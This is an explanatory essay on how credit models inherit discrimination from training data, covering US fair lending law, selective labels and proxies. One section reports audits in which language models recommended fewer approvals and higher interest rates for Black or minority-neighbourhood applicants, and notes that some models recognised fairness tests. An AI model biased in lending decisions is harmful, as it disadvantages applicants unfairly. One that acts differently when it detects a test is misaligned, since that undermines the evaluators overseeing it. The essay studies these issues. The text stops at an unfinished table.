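# Bias inherited from training data in credit models, and what explainability can do to find it

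## Credit models, their training data and the meaning of discrimination

A credit model is a formula that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default, or fail to repay. Lenders have built such models for decades from the records of earlier borrowers. Some now use machine learning, in which software searches the records for predictive patterns and the developer specifies much less in advance. The records describe people who borrowed, worked and bought homes in markets where discrimination was common, so a model can reproduce that discrimination even without data on an applicant's race or sex. Lenders and regulators have responded partly by turning to explainability, the study of methods that describe how a model reaches its outputs. Much of the evidence comes from consumer lending in the United States, where the data, tests and law are most developed.

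### From credit file to decision

When a hypothetical customer applies for a credit card, the lender requests her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from many lenders. The file shows that she is using 80% of her existing card limits, paid one bill late in the past two years and recently applied for credit three times. Each of these facts is a feature, meaning an input to the model. Such features are common in credit models. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that delinquent accounts, serious negative entries, recent credit inquiries and the ratio of debt to income were the strongest predictors of default.

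The lender's model turns the features into a score, here an estimated probability of default. In a logistic regression, the traditional method, the formula might look like this:

log-odds of default = −4 + 1.5 × (share of limits used) + 0.6 × (late payments) + 0.2 × (recent applications)

For this applicant the sum is −4 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6, or −1.6. These are log-odds, which convert to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.6), or about 17%. The lender approves only applicants who score below 15%, so it refuses her. If she had paid the one late bill on time, her score would have been 10% and she would have the card. The lender sets the 15% threshold separately from the model, by weighing what it loses on a default against what it earns on a good account.

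The numbers in the formula come from training. A learning algorithm takes a large set of past cases, each with its features and a label (the recorded outcome, usually default or repayment), and adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) describes an example by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, and two Stanford researchers, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. They used the real credit files of about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The features came from each person's file just before the application. The label recorded whether, within 24 months of opening the card, the person fell seriously behind on any credit card, had a card debt written off or went bankrupt. The team trained its models on roughly half of the applicants and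 kept the other half as test data.

A label like this exists only for people who got a card. In the test half, 108,015 of the 337,737 applicants had no label because lenders had refused them. The companies that built their own models on the same data dropped such applicants from the training set. A credit model therefore learns from the people whom earlier lenders accepted. This is called the selective labels problem.

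To judge a model, developers compare its scores with the outcomes in the test data. The usual measure in credit is the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of defaulters the model correctly flags against the share of repayers it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Suppose two defaulters scored 30% and 12%, and three repayers scored 20%, 8% and 5%. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score would not change it. Developers also use measures that penalise a probability for being far from the outcome.

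### Why some models are harder to read

The logistic regression above has three features. Real ones have more, but developers traditionally pick a limited number by hand and try to avoid inputs that overlap. FinRegLab's logistic regression used 44 features, selected automatically, and the team thought it was probably more complex than the models lenders had used before machine learning. A person can still inspect it directly, because each feature has one coefficient that applies to every applicant. In the invented formula, one more late payment multiplies the odds of default by about 1.8, whatever else is in the applicant's file.

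A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have more than one late payment, and attaches a prediction to each final branch. A boosted-tree model adds together the predictions of many small trees, with each new tree fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost is a widely used program for building such models. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step after each layer. FinRegLab trained an XGBoost model and a neural network on all 652 available features. One participating company combined five boosted-tree models that drew on 1,306 features, 962 of them generated by software.

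No single number in such a model gives the effect of a late payment, because the effect can depend on everything else in the file. A companion overview, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), gives the example of an algorithm for which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. An effect can also change direction, so that more of something lowers the risk up to a point and raises it afterwards. Features can overlap as well. Where a simple model might have one entry for past mortgage trouble, a large one may have separate entries for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. The algorithm can spread the same information across these entries in many ways, so there is no longer one obvious answer to which feature mattered.

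Lenders accept the added difficulty because it can bring greater accuracy. In FinRegLab's test data, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.820 and XGBoost reached 0.871. Given pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, XGBoost therefore ranked the defaulter as riskier in about five more pairs out of every hundred. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods that found similar gains, of three to five AUC points, for ensembles, which combine many models. The paper adds that logistic regression nevertheless remains the default in regulated retail lending. Such gains are also far from guaranteed. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports 0.8902 for a standard logistic regression and 0.8940 for XGBoost. A modified logistic regression that used account movements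 within each month reached 0.8996, statistically level with XGBoost, so better information helped as much as a more complicated algorithm on that dataset.

A lender that wants to understand its model has two options. It can restrict the model in advance, for instance by requiring that more late payments never lower the estimated risk. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists several such designs and cites the view that, on the tabular data common in lending, opaque models are probably no more accurate than readable ones. Or the lender can train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method, such as SHAP, to produce a post hoc explanation. Neither option shows where a pattern came from. For example, the coefficient of 1.5 on the share of limits used is easy to read, but it contains no information on why some groups of people have lower limits.

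### What US law counts as discrimination

Protected characteristics are traits on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended in 1976, they include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 has a separate list for housing, including home loans, which also covers disability and family status, according to HUD (2026), the federal housing department. The practices that led Congress to act were often open. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, recall testimony about lenders who required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage.

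Disparate treatment occurs when a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. Plaintiffs do not have to show prejudice or a conscious intent to discriminate. A model that raises an applicant's risk score because she is a woman would qualify, even if its developer had no view about women.

Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group and either lacks sufficient business justification or has a less harmful alternative. A disproportionate effect alone does not establish disparate impact, and courts assess a claim in three steps.

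1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it harms a protected group disproportionately. Say a lender refuses everyone whose oldest account is less than three years old, and as a result approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Hispanic applicants. Kumar and colleagues note that a bare comparison of approval rates is usually too little, since courts generally expect a comparison among applicants who are similarly qualified.
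2. **Business justification.** The lender answers that the practice serves a legitimate need. Here it might show that people with short credit histories default more often.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would have served the lender's purpose comparably well with a smaller disparity, and that the lender refused to use it. A model that also counted rent payments might predict default equally well and approve 54% of Hispanic applicants.

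The outcome of a case depends largely on how strictly a court reads the last two steps. Under the older official commentary on the Act, quoted in a bulletin from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, a practice was protected only if it met a need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. It is debatable how much accuracy a lender would have to lose before an alternative no longer served its need "as well". Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that no disparate impact challenge to credit scores had yet succeeded, partly because regulators had interpreted business necessity broadly.

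The disparate impact doctrine is now in dispute. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change in October. The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact matters a good deal for models. A developer can avoid open disparate treatment by leaving race and sex out of the features, but any discrimination the model then picks up from past records will mostly look like a neutral practice with unequal effects.

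### Three meanings of "bias"

People use the word "bias" to mean statistical error, a disparity between groups or unjust discrimination. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define it neutrally, as a systematic deviation from some norm or standard. Under this definition, two people who apply different standards can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is biased. This confusion affects research. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) criticizes technical researchers for often treating bias and discrimination as equivalent, or measuring bias without asking whether any discrimination has occurred.

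Each of the three can occur without the others. FinRegLab's label is a real example of statistical error. The bureau's data did not distinguish one card account from another, so the team had to count a default on any card, and it warned that this might make its default rates look high. If the overcount is the same for everyone, a lender that used these scores to price a single new card would overestimate every customer's risk and lose some good business, but no group would fare worse than another.

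Suppose a lender's male and female applicants differ only in how they came to apply. Most of the men are long-standing customers, while many of the women came through a debt-advice service that had recommended the lender to clients recovering from bankruptcy. An accurate model will approve a smaller share of the women than of the men. The lender should want to know about this group disparity, but it reflects who happened to apply, and nothing so far is unjust. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, make the same point about medicine, where giving more resources to higher-risk patients is unequal treatment but is also the system's purpose.

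A model can discriminate without error or disparity. Suppose that in a lender's records divorced borrowers default slightly more often than married ones with the same finances, and that the model includes marital status as a feature. Its scores are accurate. Suppose also that the divorced applicants are somewhat better off, so the lender approves 60% of each group. Neither a test for error nor a comparison of approval rates would find a problem. Yet near the threshold, the lender refuses a divorced applicant and approves a married one whose file is otherwise identical. This is disparate treatment, and the accuracy of the scores does not excuse it.

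The effects of past discrimination tend to be harder to classify. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university where systemic racism has held back minority students. A model trained on the university's records will predict lower success for such students, and for as long as the university stays as it is, the prediction may well be correct, with no statistical error. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) distinguishes between data deviating from the world as it is and the world deviating from what it would be without illegitimate discrimination. In lending, practices such as redlining, the refusal to lend in certain neighbourhoods, left some families with less wealth and thinner credit files, and their descendants may really default more often as a result.

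Inherited bias is an unjustified group difference in a model's output that comes from its training data. A high AUC is no evidence against it, because the test data have the same history as the training data. A model that reproduces the bias in that history will score better on the test data than a model that does not.

The meaning of "unjustified" in that definition is disputed. Under the legal test, a feature that truly predicts default has a business justification wherever its predictive power came from, and the next question is whether a less harmful alternative exists. Someone who thinks lenders should not profit from the after-effects of earlier discrimination will disagree about which features are justified. Waters and Honenberger suggest considering what the data are used for. Repayment records reaching back to 1931 may be acceptable as a description of the past but unfair as a basis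 for deciding who gets a loan next year. Measuring the model cannot settle that disagreement, but it can show how large the gap is, which features contribute to it and what would be lost by using a different model.

Explaining a credit model might reveal discrimination it inherited from its training data, but this would not necessarily help to remove it. In FinRegLab's experiments, some tools reliably identified features connected with a racial disparity, but dropping a few of those features made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches across many alternative models did better and did not need an explanation as a starting point.

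## How past discrimination gets into credit data

Discrimination can enter credit data in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that eliminating prejudice would not be enough. A model can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers, as they wrote in a 2015 draft, but it can also reflect biases widespread in society.

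Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, divide the problem further because they think the phrase "biased data" covers too many things to be useful. Three of their six categories concern how people build, test and use the model, and the other three concern the data. Historical bias exists when the data describe the world accurately but the world is not as it should be. Representation bias arises when the training data contain too few people from some group for the model to work well on them. Measurement bias arises when a recorded feature or label is a poor substitute for what the developer wants to know.

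Past discrimination can reach a credit model through accurate records of unequal circumstances, biased labels, selective labels, and thin or noisy credit files. It can also reach language models through their training text.

### Accurate records of unequal circumstances

From the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration, a US government agency, insured mortgages for millions of families, but its rules steered the insurance away from Black neighbourhoods. Many private lenders avoided the same areas. This practice, known as redlining, has been illegal since 1968, but its effects on wealth have persisted because a home is the main asset many families can pass on.

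Suppose two women with the same salary each want to buy a $150,000 flat. The first woman's parents owned a house and can give her $30,000, so she needs to borrow 80% of the price. The second woman's parents rented all their lives in a district where banks would not lend. She has saved $7,500 herself, so she needs to borrow 95% and will have no savings left to cover a car repair. This makes her more likely than the first woman to miss a payment. Her file contains no mistake, and a model that gives her a worse score is predicting correctly.

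Much of the racial gap in American mortgage lending seems to come from differences already present in applicants' files when loan officers review them. In 2023, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to federal figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data to estimate how much of the difference in refusals came from lenders treating similar people differently. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. Risk factors like these explained most of the disparity and left a gap of one to two percentage points, at least part of which came from other risk factors that the researchers could not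 observe directly. Unequal treatment by recent loan officers therefore explains at most a small part of the disparity.

Collecting more or cleaner data does not help here, because the records are already accurate. The remaining problem is the disagreement described earlier about which differences are unjustified.

### Biased labels

Suresh and Guttag describe two engineers. One finds that her smile detector works badly on women and fixes it by adding many more pictures of women to the training data. Her colleague is building a model to pick job candidates, using ratings that human assessors gave to earlier candidates. His model gives women lower scores, so he also collects more data on women. This doesn't help, because the new ratings come from the same assessors and have the same bias.

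The same thing happens in lending if a developer uses a past officer's decisions as labels. The model then learns to predict whom the officer would have approved rather than who would have repaid. If the officer held Hispanic applicants to a higher standard, an accurate model will do so too, and training it on more of that officer's decisions will only make it reproduce that standard more closely.

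Using actual defaults as the label avoids this problem but can introduce another, because the lender's own terms can help cause a default. Suppose two people each borrow $10,000 over three years, and the lender charges the first 12% and the second, for no good reason, 20%. Their monthly payments are about $332 and $372. If each has only $350 to spare one month, only the second will miss a payment and be recorded as having defaulted. A model trained on many such pairs will rate people like the second borrower as riskier.

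How often this happens depends on how large the unfair price differences are. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. But the difference for each borrower was small. The 2019 working paper version put it at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home. On a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 6%, that adds about $15 a month, which would push few people into default. The effect could be more serious in car lending, where an estimate cited in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra interest paid by minority borrowers at about 0.7 percentage points.

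### Selective labels

Refused applicants have no repayment label, so a prejudiced officer affects which outcomes the model learns from. This can bias the model in the opposite direction from the officer's prejudice.

Consider two groups of applicants, G and H. In each group, half of the applicants have a 5% chance of default and half have a 15% chance, so the average is 10% in both. A loan officer can tell the safer half from the riskier half, perhaps from an interview, but the data contain nothing that separates them. The officer is prejudiced against G, and so approves everyone in H but only the safer half of G. A developer could use the resulting records in three ways:

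| What the model learns to predict | Cases used | Prediction for G | Prediction for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the officer | All applicants | 50% | 100% |
| Repayment | Approved applicants | 95% | 90% |
| Approval followed by repayment | All applicants | 47.5% | 90% |

A model trained to predict past approvals reproduces the prejudice. A model trained on repayment has data on only the safe half of G, with a 5% default rate, but on all of H, with a 10% default rate. If the lender approves anyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it will now accept all of G and none of H. Counting every refused applicant as a bad loan brings the prejudice back, as the last row shows.

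Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the result in the middle row "bias reversal" and prove a general version of it. For people with the same recorded features x in group r, the prediction of a model trained on approved cases is

E[Y | x, r, approved] = μ(x, r) + E[U | x, r, U ≥ T]

Here Y is 1 if the person repays and 0 otherwise, and μ(x, r) is the true average repayment rate for people with a given x and r. U is the amount the officer's private information adds to or subtracts from that average, and T is the lowest value of U the officer will accept. In the example, μ is 90% for both groups, and U is either plus or minus five points. The officer accepts any value of U for H, so the second term averages zero and the model predicts 90%. For G the officer accepts only plus five, so the model predicts 95%. A more prejudiced officer sets a higher T for G. Raising a minimum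 never lowers the average of the values above it, so more prejudice can raise the model's predicted repayment rate for G but never lower it.

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on 2008–2013 records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped and sometimes searched pedestrians. The same logic applies to lending, although prejudice leads police to search more people and lenders to approve fewer. The researchers deleted some searches from the data to simulate officers with varying degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final model, treating them as information only the officers had. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of the population, while a model trained on whom the police searched placed more of them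 there.

A favourable prediction can still be wrong. In the example, G's true default rate is 10%, so a lender that approves the whole group expecting 5% will suffer twice the losses it planned for. The theorem also compares how a group is treated under more and less prejudiced officers, so it does not imply that the group will do better than others overall. If G had much worse recorded features than H, perhaps because of redlining, the model could still refuse most of G's members.

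The reversal also depends on several assumptions:

- **The officer knows something relevant that the data leave out.** If the officer had refused half of G at random, the remaining half would default at 10%, just like H. The model would have fewer cases from G but no reason to favour it. The same applies if an older scoring formula made the decisions using only features that are still in the data.
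- **The officer judges risk reasonably well and simply applies a stricter standard to one group.** Rambachan and Roth show that some random error in the officer's judgement does no harm to the result. They warn that it may not hold if the officer relies on stereotypes, or judges one group less accurately than another.
- **The label is accurate.** Suppose the approved applicants in G pay unfairly high prices and default at 12% as a result. The model would then rank G below H, even though the officer picked only its safest members.
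- **The model can tell which group an applicant is in.** If it has no such information, and the two groups are the same size, it learns a single default rate of about 8.3% for everyone. When other features reveal the group only partly, the change in the average gap between groups can go in either direction.

Consumer lending in the United States satisfies these conditions only in part. Developers often train models on repayment by approved applicants, as the companies in FinRegLab's study did. But the law forbids them to use race as a feature, so whether the last condition holds depends on how closely the other features correlate with race. Lenders have also long used scoring formulas for many of their decisions. Rambachan and Roth's result is a good reason not to assume that a model trained on data from prejudiced lending will have the same bias, but a much weaker reason to expect that a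 particular credit model favours the people whom earlier lenders turned away.

### Thin and noisy credit files

A credit score is more likely to be wrong when it is based on a thin file, meaning a short or sparse credit history. Someone with one card, opened last year, has given lenders much less evidence than someone who has had a mortgage, two cards and a car loan for 15 years. The resulting errors can do harm even if scores are too high as often as they are too low.

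Suppose a lender measures creditworthiness in standard deviations from the group average and approves anyone it estimates to be at least 0.5 above that average. Two applicants from different groups both have a score of +2. In the first group, the random error in scores is as large as the real variation between people, so a sensible lender gives the score half weight and estimates +1. In the second group, the standard deviation of the error is 2.2 times as large, so the lender gives the score a weight of 1/(1 + 2.2²), or about 17%, and estimates only +0.34. The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second, although their scores are identical and the lender is not prejudiced. Noisier scores hurt creditworthy applicants in this way when the cutoff for approval is above the group average. When the cutoff is below the average, noisier scores instead lead the lender to approve some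 people it should refuse.

The figure of 2.2 is Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority mortgage applicants in the United States, from *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). They combined credit bureau records for 50 million people with property records, data on 6,954 mortgage lenders, and a marketing database that included demographic information. They checked how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted later default. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers looked at whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on other debts were highly correlated with defaults on the mortgage.

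The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others, a somewhat larger difference than the 6% gain FinRegLab got by replacing logistic regression with XGBoost. Blattner and Nelson considered two explanations. The scoring model might fit these groups badly, for instance because it was trained mostly on other people or could not use race as a feature, or their credit files might contain less information. They trained separate models for each group, and also gave the disadvantaged groups more weight in training, using both simple and complex algorithms with hundreds of features. Neither change did much to close the gap. Differences in the content of the files, such as the number of loans, the length of the history and any past defaults, explained about half of it. Most of the rest occurred among people with no record of default, where Blattner and Nelson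 suspect that the groups differ in what gets reported and in how predictable default is to begin with.

Thin files are a different problem from representation bias as Suresh and Guttag define it. A lender can fix underrepresentation by adding more people to its training data, but this does not add information to any individual's thin file.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated the noise's effect on lending. They built a mathematical model of a lender that sees a credit score and some other information and approves applicants who seem safe enough. To fit the model, they needed to know how often borrowers who only just got a loan repaid it, so they used the fact that banks lend more freely shortly before an examination under the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires regulators to encourage lending to all parts of a bank's local community. In the fitted model, making scores equally precise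 for every group reduced the disparity in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it would have been efficient to approve in the first place. These figures come from a simulation that holds the rest of the mortgage market fixed, and nobody has carried out the experiment. If they are roughly right, about half of the disparity has causes other than differences in how precise the scores are.

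### The text that language models learn from

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. That writing contains prejudices about race and money, so the model could judge a loan application unfairly even if its developer never trained it on lending records.

Lenders do not normally rely on language models alone to assess credit risk. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) explains that conventional models usually do better with tables of numbers, while language models are more attractive for extracting information from text. But a language model that summarises documents or recommends decisions could still influence who gets a loan. To test for bias, researchers send a model several copies of an application that differ only in details that signal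 race.

Bowen and colleagues started with 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving the Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often, which was equivalent to lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points. It also suggested interest rates for them that averaged 0.35 percentage points higher. Both gaps were larger for applicants with low scores. The team tested eight models available in April 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all eight suggested higher rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more, partly because Meta's two models approved almost everyone.

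Lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested subtler signals. When they replaced the stated race with names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.1 points. When they used only the applicant's city, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the difference in approvals was not statistically significant. When race was stated, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest gap by about 60%.

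Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, are more sceptical about such instructions, which they think may mask a bias without removing it. They tested open models from mid-2024, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and reported that the models treated minority applicants worse on average, though not uniformly. In one simple test, a small model called Mistral set higher interest rates for Black men with low credit scores than for white men, but was more confident about approving them. They also adjusted the models' internal calculations to counteract the effect of race, which reduced the disparities by a third on average.

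Later audits disagree. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and paired each with a copy set in a mostly white neighbourhood with similar income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents. Three of the four small open models they tested rejected the original more often than the copy. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% when the neighbourhood was changed to a mostly white one. Anti-bias instructions had inconsistent effects. Telling this model to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut its average gap in rejection rates from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6, but asking it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

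The models also had to give reasons for each refusal, which offer some evidence of where the bias came from. One model, further trained on financial text, cited the applicant's credit history more often when the neighbourhood was Black or Hispanic, although the prompt contained no credit histories. Several models were more likely to cite insufficient collateral for minority neighbourhoods. Research that Agarwal and colleagues discuss found that real lenders cite it less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. So the models do not seem to be imitating real underwriting. They may be drawing on general associations between minority neighbourhoods and poverty, though an audit of this kind cannot trace an answer to a specific training text.

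Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They gave five larger and more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, synthetic hiring, lending and medical triage files that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and the ratings leaned slightly towards Black names. The models often recognised the test when the researchers asked them to rank four identical files with different names, which could have affected their answers. However, in a disguised version with files of varying quality, the models almost never described the task as a fairness test unless the question suggested it, and there was still no racial gap. The lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

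Tripathy and Buckmann also found no gap in approvals when they gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with typically Black and typically white names. However, the two sets produced different patterns of activity inside the model, and the difference grew from layer to layer. The researchers could reverse many decisions by adding this difference back into the middle layers at many times its natural strength. This shows that the model still represents race, or something close to it, in a form that could affect lending. It is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in normal use, where the signal is not amplified.

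The type of signal probably explains some of the disagreement. Stating an applicant's race, or the percentage of minority residents in the area, gives a model a much stronger cue than a name does. Agarwal and colleagues also left out credit scores, which are not in public mortgage data, and they acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The age and size of the models matter too. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, and found that the direction of the bias had reversed. Since every generation is trained on text that reflects a similar history, developers' later training must account for much of how that history affects decisions. A lender therefore cannot safely assume that an audit of one model applies to its successor.

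### How refusals affect future data

A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approves, so it can discover mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. The lender in the earlier example trained its model on repayment and expected a 5% default rate in group G. It approved the whole group, found after two years that 10% had defaulted, and corrected the error in its next model. If another model put a group's risk at 12% when it was really 7%, the lender would refuse everyone in the group, because it requires a risk below 8%. Nobody in the group would have the chance to repay, so the next set of training data would contain nothing to contradict the 12% estimate.

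Refusals also affect the applicant's own file. A 22-year-old who cannot get a first credit card builds no record of paying on time. At 30 she has a thin file, and every lender she applies to sees it because lenders share information through credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis", after the economists' term for unemployment that long outlasts its original cause. Discrimination can therefore lower someone's chances of a loan years later, even at a lender that has never discriminated against anyone.

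High prices can have a similar effect. If an unfair interest rate pushes a borrower into default, the default goes on her file and may justify a higher rate next time. Here the lender does receive new data, but the data make the original rate look correct.

A lender can reduce the problem by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse and recording what happens, though this leads to some extra defaults. It can also look at how refused applicants handled their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, but this leaves out people whom every lender refused.

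### Whether automated lenders discriminate less than people

Some of the best evidence on automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the US government supported more than $800 billion in loans to small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government fully guaranteed the loans and set their terms, so lenders had no reason to prefer safer borrowers. However, they had far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve first.

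Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied loans from the US Paycheck Protection Program and inferred business owners' race from their names and locations. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans made by fintech lenders, the technology companies with the most automated systems, compared with 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks. This comparison alone is weak evidence that automation caused the gap, because fintech lenders also made smaller loans and served areas with few bank branches. But when some small banks automated their processing during the programme, the share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses rose from a starting level of 4.4% by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. The increase was still 4.3 points after the researchers controlled for loan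 size and business characteristics.

They also obtained about 280,000 applications from an online marketplace that assigned applicants to lenders more or less at random. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to fund Black-owned businesses than other businesses, while fintech lenders were equally likely to fund both. Automation made the most difference in places with more racial hostility, as measured by racist internet searches and other indicators. This suggests that part of the improvement came from taking decisions away from prejudiced staff.

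This is strong evidence that removing people from the process can reduce discrimination, but it does not show that a credit model trained on past loans would do the same. The software checked documents such as payroll records and did not need to predict who would default, so discrimination in old repayment data had little opportunity to affect the result.

The benefit of automation is less clear in mortgage lending, where lenders have to assess risk. Bartlett and colleagues compared fintech and conventional lenders on loans where a government agency or a government-sponsored company, such as Fannie Mae, took on most of the risk of default. On loans sold to the government-sponsored companies, fintech lenders had racial gaps in interest rates similar to those of other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, fintech lenders had smaller gaps than other lenders in 2009–2015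 and, for refinancing, in 2018–2019. Their 2019 working paper also reported that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals, but that between 2009 and 2015 lenders as a whole rejected at least 740,000 minority applications because of discrimination. The abstract of the published article includes only the results on interest rates.

Other studies also report mixed results. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that lenders using automated underwriting had smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending* compared banks, credit unions and fintech lenders from 2018 to 2023 and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently received less favourable terms than white borrowers.

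Automated lenders probably treat similar applicants more alike than human lenders did, at least in deciding whom to approve. But if Bhutta and colleagues are right, unequal treatment accounts for only a small part of the recent gap in mortgage refusals, so automation can do little to close it. The automated systems they studied did not use race but still approved minority applicants less often, largely because those applicants had lower credit scores and more debt.

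## How a model that never sees race can still track it

A model without data on race can produce a racial gap in scores in two ways. The groups may differ in debt, savings or other things that affect repayment, or the model may use a permitted feature as a substitute for race. Lenders and courts have good reason to tell these apart, but both can produce the same scores.

### What counts as a proxy

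A proxy is a permitted feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected characteristic. More exactly, a feature Z is a proxy for membership of group G if, for at least one value z,

P(G | Z = z) ≠ P(G)

An input Z is a proxy for group G if learning the value of Z changes the probability that the applicant belongs to G. This condition is easy to meet. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) points out that most of the inputs lenders use, even in traditional pricing, correlate with some protected characteristic. Asking why a proxy predicts default is therefore more useful than asking whether an input is a proxy.

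A pure proxy predicts default only because it predicts group membership. Suppose lenders have overcharged Hispanic borrowers, who default more often as a result, and the data show who subscribes to a Spanish-language television channel. Subscribers will default more often than other borrowers because more of them are Hispanic. But among Hispanic borrowers, subscribers default no more often than non-subscribers, so the subscription doesn't help predict default once ethnicity is known.

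A mixed proxy is a feature that predicts default independently of race but also differs between racial groups. For example, someone using 80% of her card limits may be short of money, whatever her race. But if one group has lower limits on average, its members will also tend to use a larger share of them. Most ordinary credit features are probably mixed proxies.

A joint proxy is a combination of features that reveals a person's group even though no single feature in it does. In a hypothetical city, the north and south have equal populations, each split evenly between groups G and H. In the north, 90% of G and 10% of H use First Bank, while in the south, 10% of G and 90% of H do. If we know only where someone lives, or only whether they use First Bank, the chance that they belong to G is 50%. If we know that they live in the north and use First Bank, it is 90%. A decision tree can find this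 pattern with two splits, one on location and one on bank.

Large datasets usually contain many weak clues to a person's group, and these add up. Suppose 60% of group G and 40% of group H have some trait. Guessing a person's group from that trait is right 60% of the time. With ten independent traits of this kind, the guess is right about 73% of the time, and with fifty, about 92%.

Proposals to ban proxies differ on which ones to ban. Gillis describes a model bill by Hurley and Adebayo that would stop credit scores from using data points, or combinations of them, that are highly correlated with traits such as race. Under other proposals, it also matters whether a feature has predictive value beyond its link with the group. The share of a borrower's credit limits in use might be too correlated with race to pass the first test but still pass the second. Postcodes are the standard example of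 a proxy for race, but Gillis notes that they also contain information on local property markets, which affect mortgage defaults.

### A postcode that stands in for group

Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 borrowers from group G and 1,000 from group H. The two groups have the same finances, but the recorded default rate is 12% for G and 6% for H, perhaps because earlier lenders charged G more. The model can use postcode but not group.

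| | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|
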